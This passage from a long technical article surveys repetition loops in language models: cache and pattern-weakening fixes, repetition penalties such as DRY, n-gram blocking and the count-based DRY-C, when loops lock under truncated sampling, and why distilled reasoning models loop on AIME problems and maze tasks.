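| Qwen3-1.7B | Repeated revision | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Repeated revision | 94.7% | 2.3% |

Average length fell from about 2,400–2,500 tokens to 1,300–1,500, mostly because the models stopped on their own. The main results measure variety and length, not whether the extracted data were correct. The revision prompt also told the model to repeat a process, so some repetition was a reasonable response to it.

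Constantly removing parts of the cache still left 79.8 per cent of runs in loops, so it mattered what was removed and when. The large drop with LoopGuard is strong evidence that stored copies help sustain a loop in small models. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had also tested deleting an equal number of other recent tokens at the same moments.

### Weakening persistent patterns in memory

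LoopGuard deletes tokens, but a text can also stagnate while its wording keeps changing. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) looked for persistent patterns in the cached values. They measured the correlation λ between each pattern's strength at one token and at the next. A pattern with λ close to 1 changes very slowly. As one text began to collapse, a single persistent pattern came to dominate some layers.

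Reinforced Mode Regulation weakens patterns with λ above 0.8. Each adjustment removes about 70 per cent of the pattern from the newest token's value, but only about 6 per cent from the value of a token 500 places back. The method leaves the keys unchanged because altering them would change which tokens receive attention.

In their main test, Du and Tanaka-Ishii gave Qwen3-4B-Base the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. They judged the next 1,000 tokens by correlation dimension, a measure of how widely the model's next-token distributions range. A loop returns to nearly the same few distributions, so its dimension is low. At a temperature of 0.7, weakening persistent patterns raised the share of texts that stayed above the dimension threshold from 8 to 56 per cent. Weakening random patterns helped less, so the improvement depended partly on choosing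 persistent ones.

The researchers also adjusted the temperature at every step to keep the model's uncertainty constant. When that uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely tokens, 5 per cent of texts avoided collapse without the method and 33 per cent did with it. The model can therefore get stuck even when its next token is always uncertain.

These figures come from one prompt and count collapse rather than exact loops. Many texts still collapsed, so either the persistent patterns don't explain every failure or they need stronger treatment.

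### Keeping useful repetition

Suppressing all copying would impair useful tasks, such as continuing a table or reusing commands in a program. According to a summary by Lazaridis and colleagues, a 2025 study by Doan, Hiraoka and Inui reduced repetition by disabling components according to their depth in the network, while preserving the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. This suggests that harmful and useful copying are at least partly separable.

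The other methods did little damage on general tests. The Gemma edits changed scores on five benchmarks by between −0.9 and +2.0 percentage points. On questions about long documents, a model scored 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had two language models rate texts that had not collapsed, and detected no loss of quality from their method.

But these benchmarks rarely require long stretches of repetition. In the new test on lists, the two-neuron edit to E2B reduced the share of required items that appeared from 79.5 to 69.5 per cent.

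The edited 31B model lost a useful check that the original often made before giving its list of constellations. The original went through the alphabet looking for missing names, ending with "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. The loop detector wrongly flagged some of these repeated lines as a loop, though the answers ended normally. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the original gave a complete list in five of eight attempts and the edited model in one. In the edited model's other attempts, the final check was missing and the model kept correcting itself without finishing.

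## 2017–2026: repetition penalties and when a loop cannot be escaped

Operators usually treat loops with a repetition penalty and rarely edit a model's neurons or memory. The penalty lowers the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text before the decoding rule picks the next token. It works with any model and needs no training, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to copy. It can also suppress repeats that a text needs, such as the quotation marks in a data file.

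### Blocking repeated sequences

The strictest remedy forbids repeats outright. The summariser that Paulus and colleagues built in 2017 could never write the same three-word sequence twice. Later software offers this rule, called n-gram blocking, for sequences of any length *n*:

P(token) = 0 if the last *n* − 1 tokens followed by this token already occur in the text

N-gram blocking prevents any run of *n* tokens from occurring twice, so exact loops stop almost at once. The rule suits short summaries, but in longer text it also blocks repeated names and fixed expressions. With *n* = 3, once "the United States" has appeared, the model can generate "the United" again but cannot follow it with "States".

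In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that blocking lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, from 79.2 to 71.4 per cent. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects.

### Dividing the scores

A softer penalty came from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, who wanted a model to answer factual questions reliably. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes picks a wrong city. Greedy decoding picks Canberra but tends to loop. They therefore kept greedy decoding and divided the score of every token already in the text by a number θ:

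P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/(*T*θᵢ)) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/(*T*θⱼ))

Here θᵢ equals θ if token *i* has already appeared and 1 otherwise. Keskar and colleagues recommended a θ of about 1.2.

The formula fails for negative scores, because dividing −4 by 1.2 gives −3.3, which makes the repeated token more likely. Hugging Face learned of the problem in 2019, and its software now divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it.

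*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) argues that a deeper problem remains. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the effect of the penalty. Suppose a repeated token scores 4 and a new one scores 3, giving the repeated token a probability of 73 per cent. With θ = 1.3, its score falls to 3.08 and its probability to 52 per cent. If the scores are 14 and 13, the initial probabilities are the same, but the penalty lowers the repeated token's score to 10.77 and its probability to 10 per cent.

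Hollows tested this on five models by adding 5 to every score in one run and subtracting 5 in another. Without a penalty, greedy decoding produced identical text in both runs. With a penalty of θ = 1.3, between 58 and 96 per cent of the tokens differed. Most of these differences follow from a single early one, since two texts rarely match again after they diverge. But the result shows that the same penalty can affect models very differently, because training doesn't fix where a model's scores lie relative to zero.

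The penalty clearly damages text that must follow a strict format. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, generate JSON data to match 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97 per cent of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5 per cent at θ = 1.1 and 23 per cent at θ = 1.3.

JSON needs the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. If a repeated token has the highest score, *z*, and the runner-up is new to the text, the penalty makes greedy decoding choose the runner-up whenever the gap between them is less than

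*z* × (1 − 1/θ)

For a logit of *z* = 20 and a penalty of θ = 1.3, the penalty lowers the logit by 4.6 points. A token that leads another by 4.6 points is about 100 times as likely, so the penalty can cause a different token to replace a bracket that was almost certain.

One repair is to convert the scores to log-probabilities before applying the penalty. The penalty then raises the probability of each repeated token to the power θ and rescales the results. With θ = 1.3, this kept 97 per cent of the JSON outputs valid. But it is much less effective against loops, because it hardly changes a probability close to 1. At the same θ, 0.999 becomes 0.9987 before rescaling. On four of the seven models that Hollows compared, no value of θ up to 10 made the repaired penalty match the ordinary penalty's effect on repetition at 1.15.

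Another workaround is to exempt common tokens from the penalty. NovelAI, a story-writing service, lists the tokens it can exempt in its *Repetition Penalty Whitelist*. They include the line break, quotation marks, all ten digits, and words such as "the" and "not".

### Subtracting from the scores

Many commercial services offer presence and frequency penalties, which subtract from the score instead of dividing it:

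new score = *z* − α × (1 if the token has appeared, otherwise 0) − β × (number of times it has appeared)

The presence penalty, α, is applied once to any token that has already appeared, while the frequency penalty, β, is added again for each use. Neither depends on where the scores lie relative to zero.

The frequency penalty grows each time a token appears, so it can eventually suppress even the most ordinary tokens. At β = 0.3, a comma that has appeared 50 times loses 15 points, which divides its odds by about 3 million. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that this setting caused a new kind of repetition in QwQ-32B, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Under greedy decoding, the model repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to repeating another.

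Ginart and colleagues proposed a penalty based on data compression. A compressor saves space by replacing a repeated stretch with a pointer to the earlier copy, so a token that continues a repeat needs few extra bits. Their penalty raises each token's score in proportion to the extra bits it would need, which favours tokens that don't continue a repeat. They report that reasoning models using this penalty could run with greedy decoding without looping or losing ability, while the standard penalties in some cases left loops in 4 per cent or more of outputs. They expect their penalty to do worse on requests that call for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times.

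Penalties on single tokens also affect when a text ends. EOS has not yet appeared in a new text, so penalizing tokens that have appeared makes EOS more likely. If EOS has a probability of 5 per cent and every other candidate has appeared before, a presence penalty of 1 raises EOS to 12.5 per cent. In a chat, a penalty can instead make stopping less likely if it counts the whole conversation, because each earlier message ended with an end-of-turn token.

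### Penalising the next step of a copy

A loop repeats tokens in the same order, whereas ordinary text reuses them in new orders. In 2024, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed a penalty called DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", that uses this difference. For each candidate token, DRY finds the longest stretch at the end of the text that also occurs earlier and was followed by that token. If the stretch has *n* tokens and *n* is at least *L*,

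penalty = λ × *b*^(*n* − *L*)

The usual settings are λ = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *L* = 2. Suppose a text reads "I like green tea. I like green". The last three words have occurred before, followed by "tea", so "tea" loses 1.4 points and no other word loses any. If ten tokens matched, the penalty would be about 70 points.

A long table or dialogue repeats its formatting on every line, so DRY also has sequence breakers. These are tokens that contain a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. DRY never penalises them, and it stops counting matching tokens when it reaches one.

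Weidmann and colleagues compared the penalties on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. They also tested a placebo that changed the scores of random tokens as often as DRY changed scores. The table also gives Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Method | Tokens that extended a repeat | GSM8K accuracy, Llama-3-70B |
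|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 92.1% |
| Placebo | 12.1% | – |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | – |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | – |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% | 88.4% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 92.0% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 81.2% |

The placebo result shows that DRY works by finding matches, not by adding disturbance. On tables and dialogues, DRY penalised a necessary formatting token at 28.4 per cent of steps without breakers and at 1.2 per cent with them. Human raters preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 in 64 per cent of cases, and preferred the multiplicative penalty's formatting in 8 per cent.

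The main tests used pure sampling and stopped after 256 tokens, so they show little about loops that run for thousands of tokens. Their measure also counts harmless reuse. The multiplicative penalty did better than DRY on a different measure, with loops beginning after an average of 137 tokens compared with 107.

### The chance that a loop survives

The penalties so far treat all repetition as something to reduce. In their October 2026 preprint *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang asked instead when a model that has started to loop can still get out.

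As long as the loop continues, the text is completely predictable, so the chance of continuing at each step is a fixed number. Let *Q*₁ be the probability that the model completes one more copy, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in it. Let *Q*₂ be the probability that it then completes another, and so on. Then

P(at least *m* more copies) = *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ × … × *Q*ₘ

If every token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.999, then *Q*, the probability of repeating the whole phrase, is about 0.99. If *Q* stays at 0.99, the expected number of further copies is 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99. If *Q* varies but never rises above 0.99, the expected number is at most 99. Self-reinforcement usually raises *Q*, however, and if *Q* stays at 0.9999, the expected number is 9,999.

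Researchers can calculate this without waiting for a loop by repeating a phrase in the model's input, as Xu and colleagues did to measure self-reinforcement.

Under pure sampling, the model has some chance of leaving a loop at every step. Truncation can remove that chance by leaving the repeating token as the only choice. Top-p sampling at 0.9 does this once the token's probability reaches 0.9, which also excludes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Escape becomes impossible only when this happens at every step of the repeated phrase and keeps happening each time the phrase repeats.

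| Decoding rule | When a step locks |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling, at any temperature | Never |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | The repeating token has a probability of at least 0.9 |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p, p = 0.9 | Always at 0.823 or above, sometimes below |
| Min-p, 0.1 | The repeating token is more than ten times as probable as any other |
| Greedy | The repeating token is the most probable |

Min-p, another truncation rule, drops every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the highest one.

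The figure of 0.823 comes from converting probabilities to odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/0.7, so the odds before temperature is applied must be 9^0.7, or about 4.66 to 1, which is a probability of 0.823. If the remaining probability is spread over many tokens instead of one, the temperature shrinks each of them further, and the step locks at a probability below 0.823.

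The order of temperature and truncation therefore matters. Hugging Face's software applies temperature first by default. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first, which leaves the threshold at 0.9.

### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

Subtracting *d* from a token's score divides its odds against every unpenalised token by e^*d*. With top-p at 0.9, a step locks once the odds after the penalty reach 9 to 1, which requires odds of 9e^*d* to 1 before the penalty. The table gives the probability at which a lock is certain.

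| Largest possible penalty | Odds needed | Probability of the repeating token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 24 to 1 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 67 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 181 to 1 | 0.9945 |

A penalty with an upper limit only raises the threshold, so it helps only if self-reinforcement levels off below the new threshold. In the models that Chen and Wang tested, the typical odds of the repeating token after 200 copies were between about 400 to 1 and more than 60 million to 1.

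A penalty that keeps growing can overcome any fixed preference. Other tokens in the text also carry penalties, so the guarantee depends on tokens that have not yet appeared, which carry none. If the repeating token has a probability of 0.999 and all unused tokens together have 0.0001, the difference between their logarithms is 9.2. A lock requires a difference of at least 2.2, the logarithm of 9, which leaves a margin of 7.0. If a frequency penalty grows by 0.5 with each copy, the step can't lock from the fifteenth copy onwards.

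A frequency penalty stops growing if the software counts only recent tokens. llama.cpp counts the last 64 by default. If a token occurs once in a repeating 16-token phrase, that window contains at most four copies of it, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the token's logit by at most 2.

### Tests on eleven models

Chen and Wang tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each on 150 phrases. Most of the phrases were English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, and the rest were lines of dialogue, list items and code. They repeated each phrase up to 200 times and counted it as locked if every step in the last ten copies was locked. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the models.

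| Decoding rule | Phrases that stayed locked |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 85–100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p, p = 0.9 | 89–100% |
| Top-p with a presence penalty of 1 | 19–100% |
| Top-p with a frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Top-p with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Top-p with a frequency penalty, whole text | 0% |
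| Top-p with DRY | 0–2% |

Gemma-2-2B had the lowest percentage of locked phrases under every penalty except DRY. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77 per cent of phrases locked.

These results support the distinction between limited and growing penalties. They don't show how often models loop in normal use, because the researchers supplied the copies. They also don't show that the frequency penalty is a good choice. In a later test on Llama-3.1-8B, a frequency penalty of 0.1 over nearly the whole text cut the number of loops that ran to the limit from 54 to 7, but the share of requested items that the model wrote fell from 66 to 43 per cent.

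### Loops in prose and in structured text

Chen and Wang tested how often loops arise on their own by giving models ordinary writing tasks and 24 tasks with structured output, such as JSON, tables, logs, lists and dialogue. They used the sampling settings recommended by each model's developers, where available, and allowed up to 3,000 new tokens. They defined a loop as a span of at least four tokens that occurred five or more times in a row, with the repetitions filling at least 60 tokens in total.

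| Model | Loops in prose | Loops in structured text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 1.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | – | 33.6% |

Instruction tuning has therefore not removed loops from small models, even with truncated sampling. Structured text probably makes loops more likely because each line already repeats the layout of the one before. Larger models seem to loop less. On another set of prompts, Qwen3-4B looped in 15.6 per cent of outputs and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 in 4.5 per cent. All these models ran in compressed versions, and none was among the largest available in 2026, so the rates may not apply to leading commercial systems.

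Locks explain only part of the problem. Chen and Wang turned truncation off, so no step could lock, and kept the temperature at 0.6. Loops still ran to the limit in 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B, compared with 59 under the default settings, and in 40 from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 54. At a temperature of 1, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A very small chance of escaping a loop can have almost the same effect as no chance. In Qwen3-8B, the typical chance of leaving a loop after 200 copies was about 1 in 6,300 per copy, even under pure sampling. With a 20-token phrase and 3,000 tokens left, the model would have room for 150 more copies, and at that rate the loop would last to the end about 98 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues' proof still applies, so the text would end eventually, but the model would usually reach the token limit first.

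### DRY's blind spot

DRY's penalty grows with the length of the match, and breakers limit that length. If the longest run of tokens without a breaker in the repeated phrase is *g*, the penalty on the next token of the loop can't exceed

λ × *b*^(*g* − 1 − *L*)

however many copies the text already contains. At the usual settings, the limit is 1.4 points for *g* = 4, 4.3 for *g* = 6 and 13.1 for *g* = 8. A JSON record with a quotation mark or colon every few tokens can therefore repeat forever, with DRY applying the same small penalty each time.

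Chen and Wang checked this by inserting colons at regular intervals into sentences that locked without DRY. Under DRY, 61 per cent stayed locked with a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2 per cent did with one after every eight. With semicolons, which are not breakers, none of the 2,843 stayed locked.

Free generation showed the same pattern. Six models produced 199 loops with DRY on, and in every loop the longest run without a breaker was at most seven tokens. Some of these may be loops that DRY redirected. In one group of tests, the total number of loops fell by more than half with DRY on, but the number with runs of at most five tokens rose from 70 to 83.

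Neither of the two models tested without the breakers looped, but the share of valid JSON outputs fell from 31 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 27 to 11 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are rough because only 45 outputs from each model were in JSON.

### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang proposed a second penalty that counts how often a continuation has occurred. For each candidate token, it looks back over 4,096 tokens for places where the same 24 tokens came before and the candidate came next. If it finds *c* such places, and *c* is at least 2,

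penalty = 0.8 × 3^(*c* − 2)

The penalty is 0.8 points after two earlier occurrences, 7.2 after four and 64.8 after six. Breakers don't interrupt the count. The largest margin Chen and Wang measured in any model was 37.6 points, which the penalty exceeds after six occurrences. Their version, DRY-C, applies the larger of this penalty and DRY's own.

The table shows how many structured outputs looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, out of 360 for each model and setting.

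| Model | Default sampling | DRY | DRY-C | Count penalty without DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 119 | 53 | 0 | 1 |
| Total of 1,800 | 319 | 150 | 0 | 1 |

Loops still began in 34 of the 1,800 outputs with DRY-C, but they ended after a few copies. The typical loop lasted six copies in Qwen3-4B and five in Llama-3.1-8B.

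Some exact loops turned into near-copies. In Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with no exact loop but mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9 per cent with DRY to 12.2 per cent with DRY-C. The total share of repetitive outputs, exact or not, still fell from 21.1 to 14.4 per cent.

### What the penalties cost

DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics. Chen and Wang used the GSM8K problems and MATH-500, a harder set, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

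| Model and test | Default sampling | DRY | DRY-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

Derivations repeat expressions from one line to the next, and DRY starts to penalise a repetition after a few tokens. In one case with DRY, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2), then gave (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2) as its final answer. With DRY, the same model failed 85 MATH-500 problems that it had solved without it, and in 58 of these it reached the token limit before finishing.

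Weidmann and colleagues had found almost no loss on GSM8K. Their model was much larger, and their version of DRY looked back only 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. With the shorter range, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but stayed 9.2 points below its default score, so the range explains only part of the difference. Nobody has yet tested a large model on the harder problems.

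The penalties do the most harm when a user asks for repetition. On twelve tasks, such as copying a sentence eight times or adding the same chorus after each verse, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 95 per cent of the time by default and Qwen3-4B 91 per cent. With DRY, their success rates fell to 10 and 12 per cent, and DRY-C did no better. Ten other tasks required each record to contain the same note of more than 25 tokens. Both models scored zero on all ten with either penalty. Some outputs had extra spaces in later copies of the note, so the copies no longer matched.

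The count penalty without DRY avoids much of this damage. Mathematics scores stayed within 1 point of the default, because derivations rarely repeat the same 24 tokens several times. On a stricter set of 16 copying tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 76 of 160 attempts, compared with 29 under DRY and 126 by default. But on lists, four of the five models wrote a smaller share of the requested items than with DRY, by 4 to 7 percentage points, though the share was still higher than by default.

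Even this penalty can't distinguish a loop from correct repetition. A model writing a song with ten identical choruses and a model stuck on the chorus produce the same tokens for a while, and only the request shows how many choruses there should be.

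## 2025–2026: repetition loops return in reasoning models

Loops had become rare in chat assistants by 2023, but they returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In it, the model often restates the question, tries an approach, flags a possible mistake and starts again. Even a successful chain of thought returns to an earlier point many times, and a loop can start at each return.

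Developers of reasoning models warned users about repetition loops. The Chinese company DeepSeek recommends running its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". On the model page for *QwQ-32B*, Alibaba's Qwen team similarly recommends a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95 instead of greedy decoding. The team repeated the warning for its Qwen3 models. The advice doesn't explain why models trained to reason their way to an answer would need random sampling to do so.

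### Loops on competition mathematics

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine openly available reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

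Most of the models were distilled, which here means they were students trained on chains of thought generated by a larger teacher. The teacher was QwQ-32B for the OpenThinker3 students and DeepSeek-R1 for the DeepSeek-distilled students. The table gives loop rates at temperature 0 under the main definition and under a looser one, which only required a 10-gram to appear 10 times.

| Model | Loops, main definition | Loops, looser definition |
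|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% | 49% |

Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only the looser definition flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as ordinary reuse of a formula. Loop rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different detectors.

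All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, and most looped more on hard problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13 per cent of those to the 20 easiest.

If a student model had copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly, greedy decoding would produce the same text from both, and the student would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the looping to errors in learning. The comparison shows that the OpenThinker3 students are imperfect copies, but it doesn't show which errors cause the loops.

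Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 per cent of responses and, unlike the other models, looped more often on easy problems. It often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" instead of stopping. A version with some additional reinforcement learning looped about as often, in 45 per cent of responses.

### When the right step is hard to learn

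Suppose that a teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the beginning with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always moves forward. Now suppose that a student can't tell which of five possible steps is right, although it can easily learn to go back. If each of the five is right equally often, the student's average loss is

loss = −0.3 × log *q*₀ − 0.7 × (log *q*₁ + … + log *q*₅)/5

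where *q*₀ is the probability it gives to going back and *q*₁ to *q*₅ are the probabilities of the five steps. The loss is lowest when *q*₀ is 0.3 and each of the others is 0.7/5, or 0.14. Going back is now the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding goes back every time. With only two possible steps, each would get 0.35 and the student would move forward, but with three or more it goes back.

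The student's predictions are as good as they can be given what it can distinguish. Under pure sampling, it would still move forward 70 per cent of the time, though usually in the wrong direction. Greedy decoding always picks the single most likely action, which is to stay put, because the student's uncertainty splits the probability of moving among several directions. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

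They tested this with a maze-like task. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, each four steps long, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The model reads a list of all the connections, labelled with random numbers, and must write a route from start to goal. At each point, the teacher's routes move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Past the junction, every point has only one way forward, so choosing the branch is the only hard step.

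Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on 2 million such routes. With greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.48 per cent of tests, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time. When the branches were only two steps long, the model learned to choose correctly and almost never looped.

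These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the earlier version, Pipis and colleagues had not excluded the padding tokens in the maze data from training, so they retrained the affected models. Some results changed, but the main conclusions did not. The error did not affect the tests on existing reasoning models.

Real chains of thought are harder to analyse, but one AIME example looks similar. The problem pairs 12 letters at random to form six two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating, until it reached the length limit, that each word's letters are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher continue it with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did.

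They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to check each for a useful insight into the problem. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. The student therefore gave too little probability to continuations that made progress, as the maze model did, but we can't tell from a single problem how common this is.

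### Errors that persist over time

A second maze experiment removed the hard choice by having the teacher pick one of the five branches at random on every visit to the junction. The teacher followed that branch to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect copy of the teacher would give each branch a probability of 20 per cent. The trained model came close, with errors of around 5 percentage points.

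Those small errors caused loops because they barely changed from one visit to the next. The same branch ranked first on 80 per cent of consecutive visits, compared with about 20 per cent if the errors had been random each time. With greedy decoding, the model went down its most visited branch about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44 per cent of tests. At the positive temperatures tested, it reached the goal about 99 per cent of the time.

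Pipis and colleagues conclude that preferences between branches are partly built into the model, because the second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits. Self-reinforcement could make a model prefer a branch it has already chosen, but greedy decoding never chose the second-ranked one.

Even a perfect copy of this teacher could fail under greedy decoding. Its five branches would be exactly tied, so the outcome would depend on how the software breaks ties. If the software always picked the lowest-numbered token, the copy would take the same branch on every visit and reach the goal in only one test in five. The teacher succeeds because it chooses at random, and greedy decoding removes that randomness.

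Pipis and colleagues removed the loops by making the teacher keep track of failed branches. After a branch failed, the teacher lowered its probability by 10 percentage points and divided those points equally among the untried branches. On the second visit, the failed branch therefore had a probability of 10 per cent and each of the others 22.5 per cent. That gap is larger than the model's errors. With greedy decoding, the new model never repeated a branch and always reached the goal.

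Another variation shows how the two causes can combine. The teacher chose among ten branches, taking the right one half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5 per cent of the time. Suppose the student can't tell the branches apart until it has tried one and reached a dead end. It can then recognise that branch as a wrong one the teacher visits, and gives it a probability of 12.5 per cent. It splits the other 87.5 per cent equally among the nine untried branches, about 9.7 per cent each, so greedy decoding picks the known dead end again.

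The trained model behaved much like this. It visited one branch about 17 times on average and succeeded in 15 per cent of tests with greedy decoding, compared with 80 per cent at a temperature of 1. Pipis and colleagues offer the calculation as a possible explanation. In a second AIME trace with the same pattern, OpenThinker3-1.5B makes an algebra mistake, reaches a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake several more times.

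### What temperature leaves unfixed

Raising the temperature lets a model leave a loop, but doesn't teach it the right step. Pipis and colleagues tested this by returning to the maze with the hard choice and letting the teacher explore. At the junction, the teacher now took the right branch with probability 0.5, took one of the wrong branches with probability 0.2, and went back with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the branches apart would still choose each equally often, so it would take the right one on 14 per cent of visits, compared with the teacher's 50.

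At a temperature of 1, the trained model's routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect copy of the teacher. The model reached the goal within the token budget in 72 per cent of tests, while the teacher nearly always did. In the maze without a hard choice, where the model's errors were small, its routes at the same temperature were as long as the teacher's.

The figure of 2.74 applies only to the maze. In the AIME tests, the OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, where most loops had disappeared. This fits the same explanation, though small models may also need more text for other reasons.

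### A few looping examples

The maze also shows one way self-reinforcement can arise. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training route in a thousand with a route that went back and forth between the start and the junction without choosing a branch. As a loop continued, the probability of going back rose towards 1 in the new model, whereas it had stayed roughly level or fallen in the original.

Accurate imitation can explain this rise. An ordinary route goes from the start to the junction and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so it makes six of these trips in a row about once in 12,000 attempts. The looping examples make up one in 1,000. After six trips, the text is about 12 times as likely to be a looping example as an ordinary route, so a good model should predict a seventh.

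At a temperature of 0.2, in the version where the teacher never explored, the change made the student return from the junction to the start an average of 34 times, up from 6, and halved its success rate to 10 per cent. The teacher's ordinary routes rarely contain so many returns in a row, but a student that has difficulty at the junction can easily produce them, and it then copies the only examples that resemble its own output.

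### Arithmetic and puzzles designed to cause loops

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion about model size. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen because they tend to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and others involve logical paradoxes or puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

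Duan and colleagues distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. They found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, and attributed loops to the way models generate text rather than to limited capacity. But their results for two model families look different when the two types of loop are considered separately.

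| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Statement loops became less common as models got larger in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. Numerical loops did not, and in Qwen3 they increased, which kept the total almost level. Base and instruction-tuned models produced numerical loops about as often as reasoning models did, but they produced statement loops in fewer than 3 per cent of outputs. The studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, at least on statement loops, which are specific to reasoning models.

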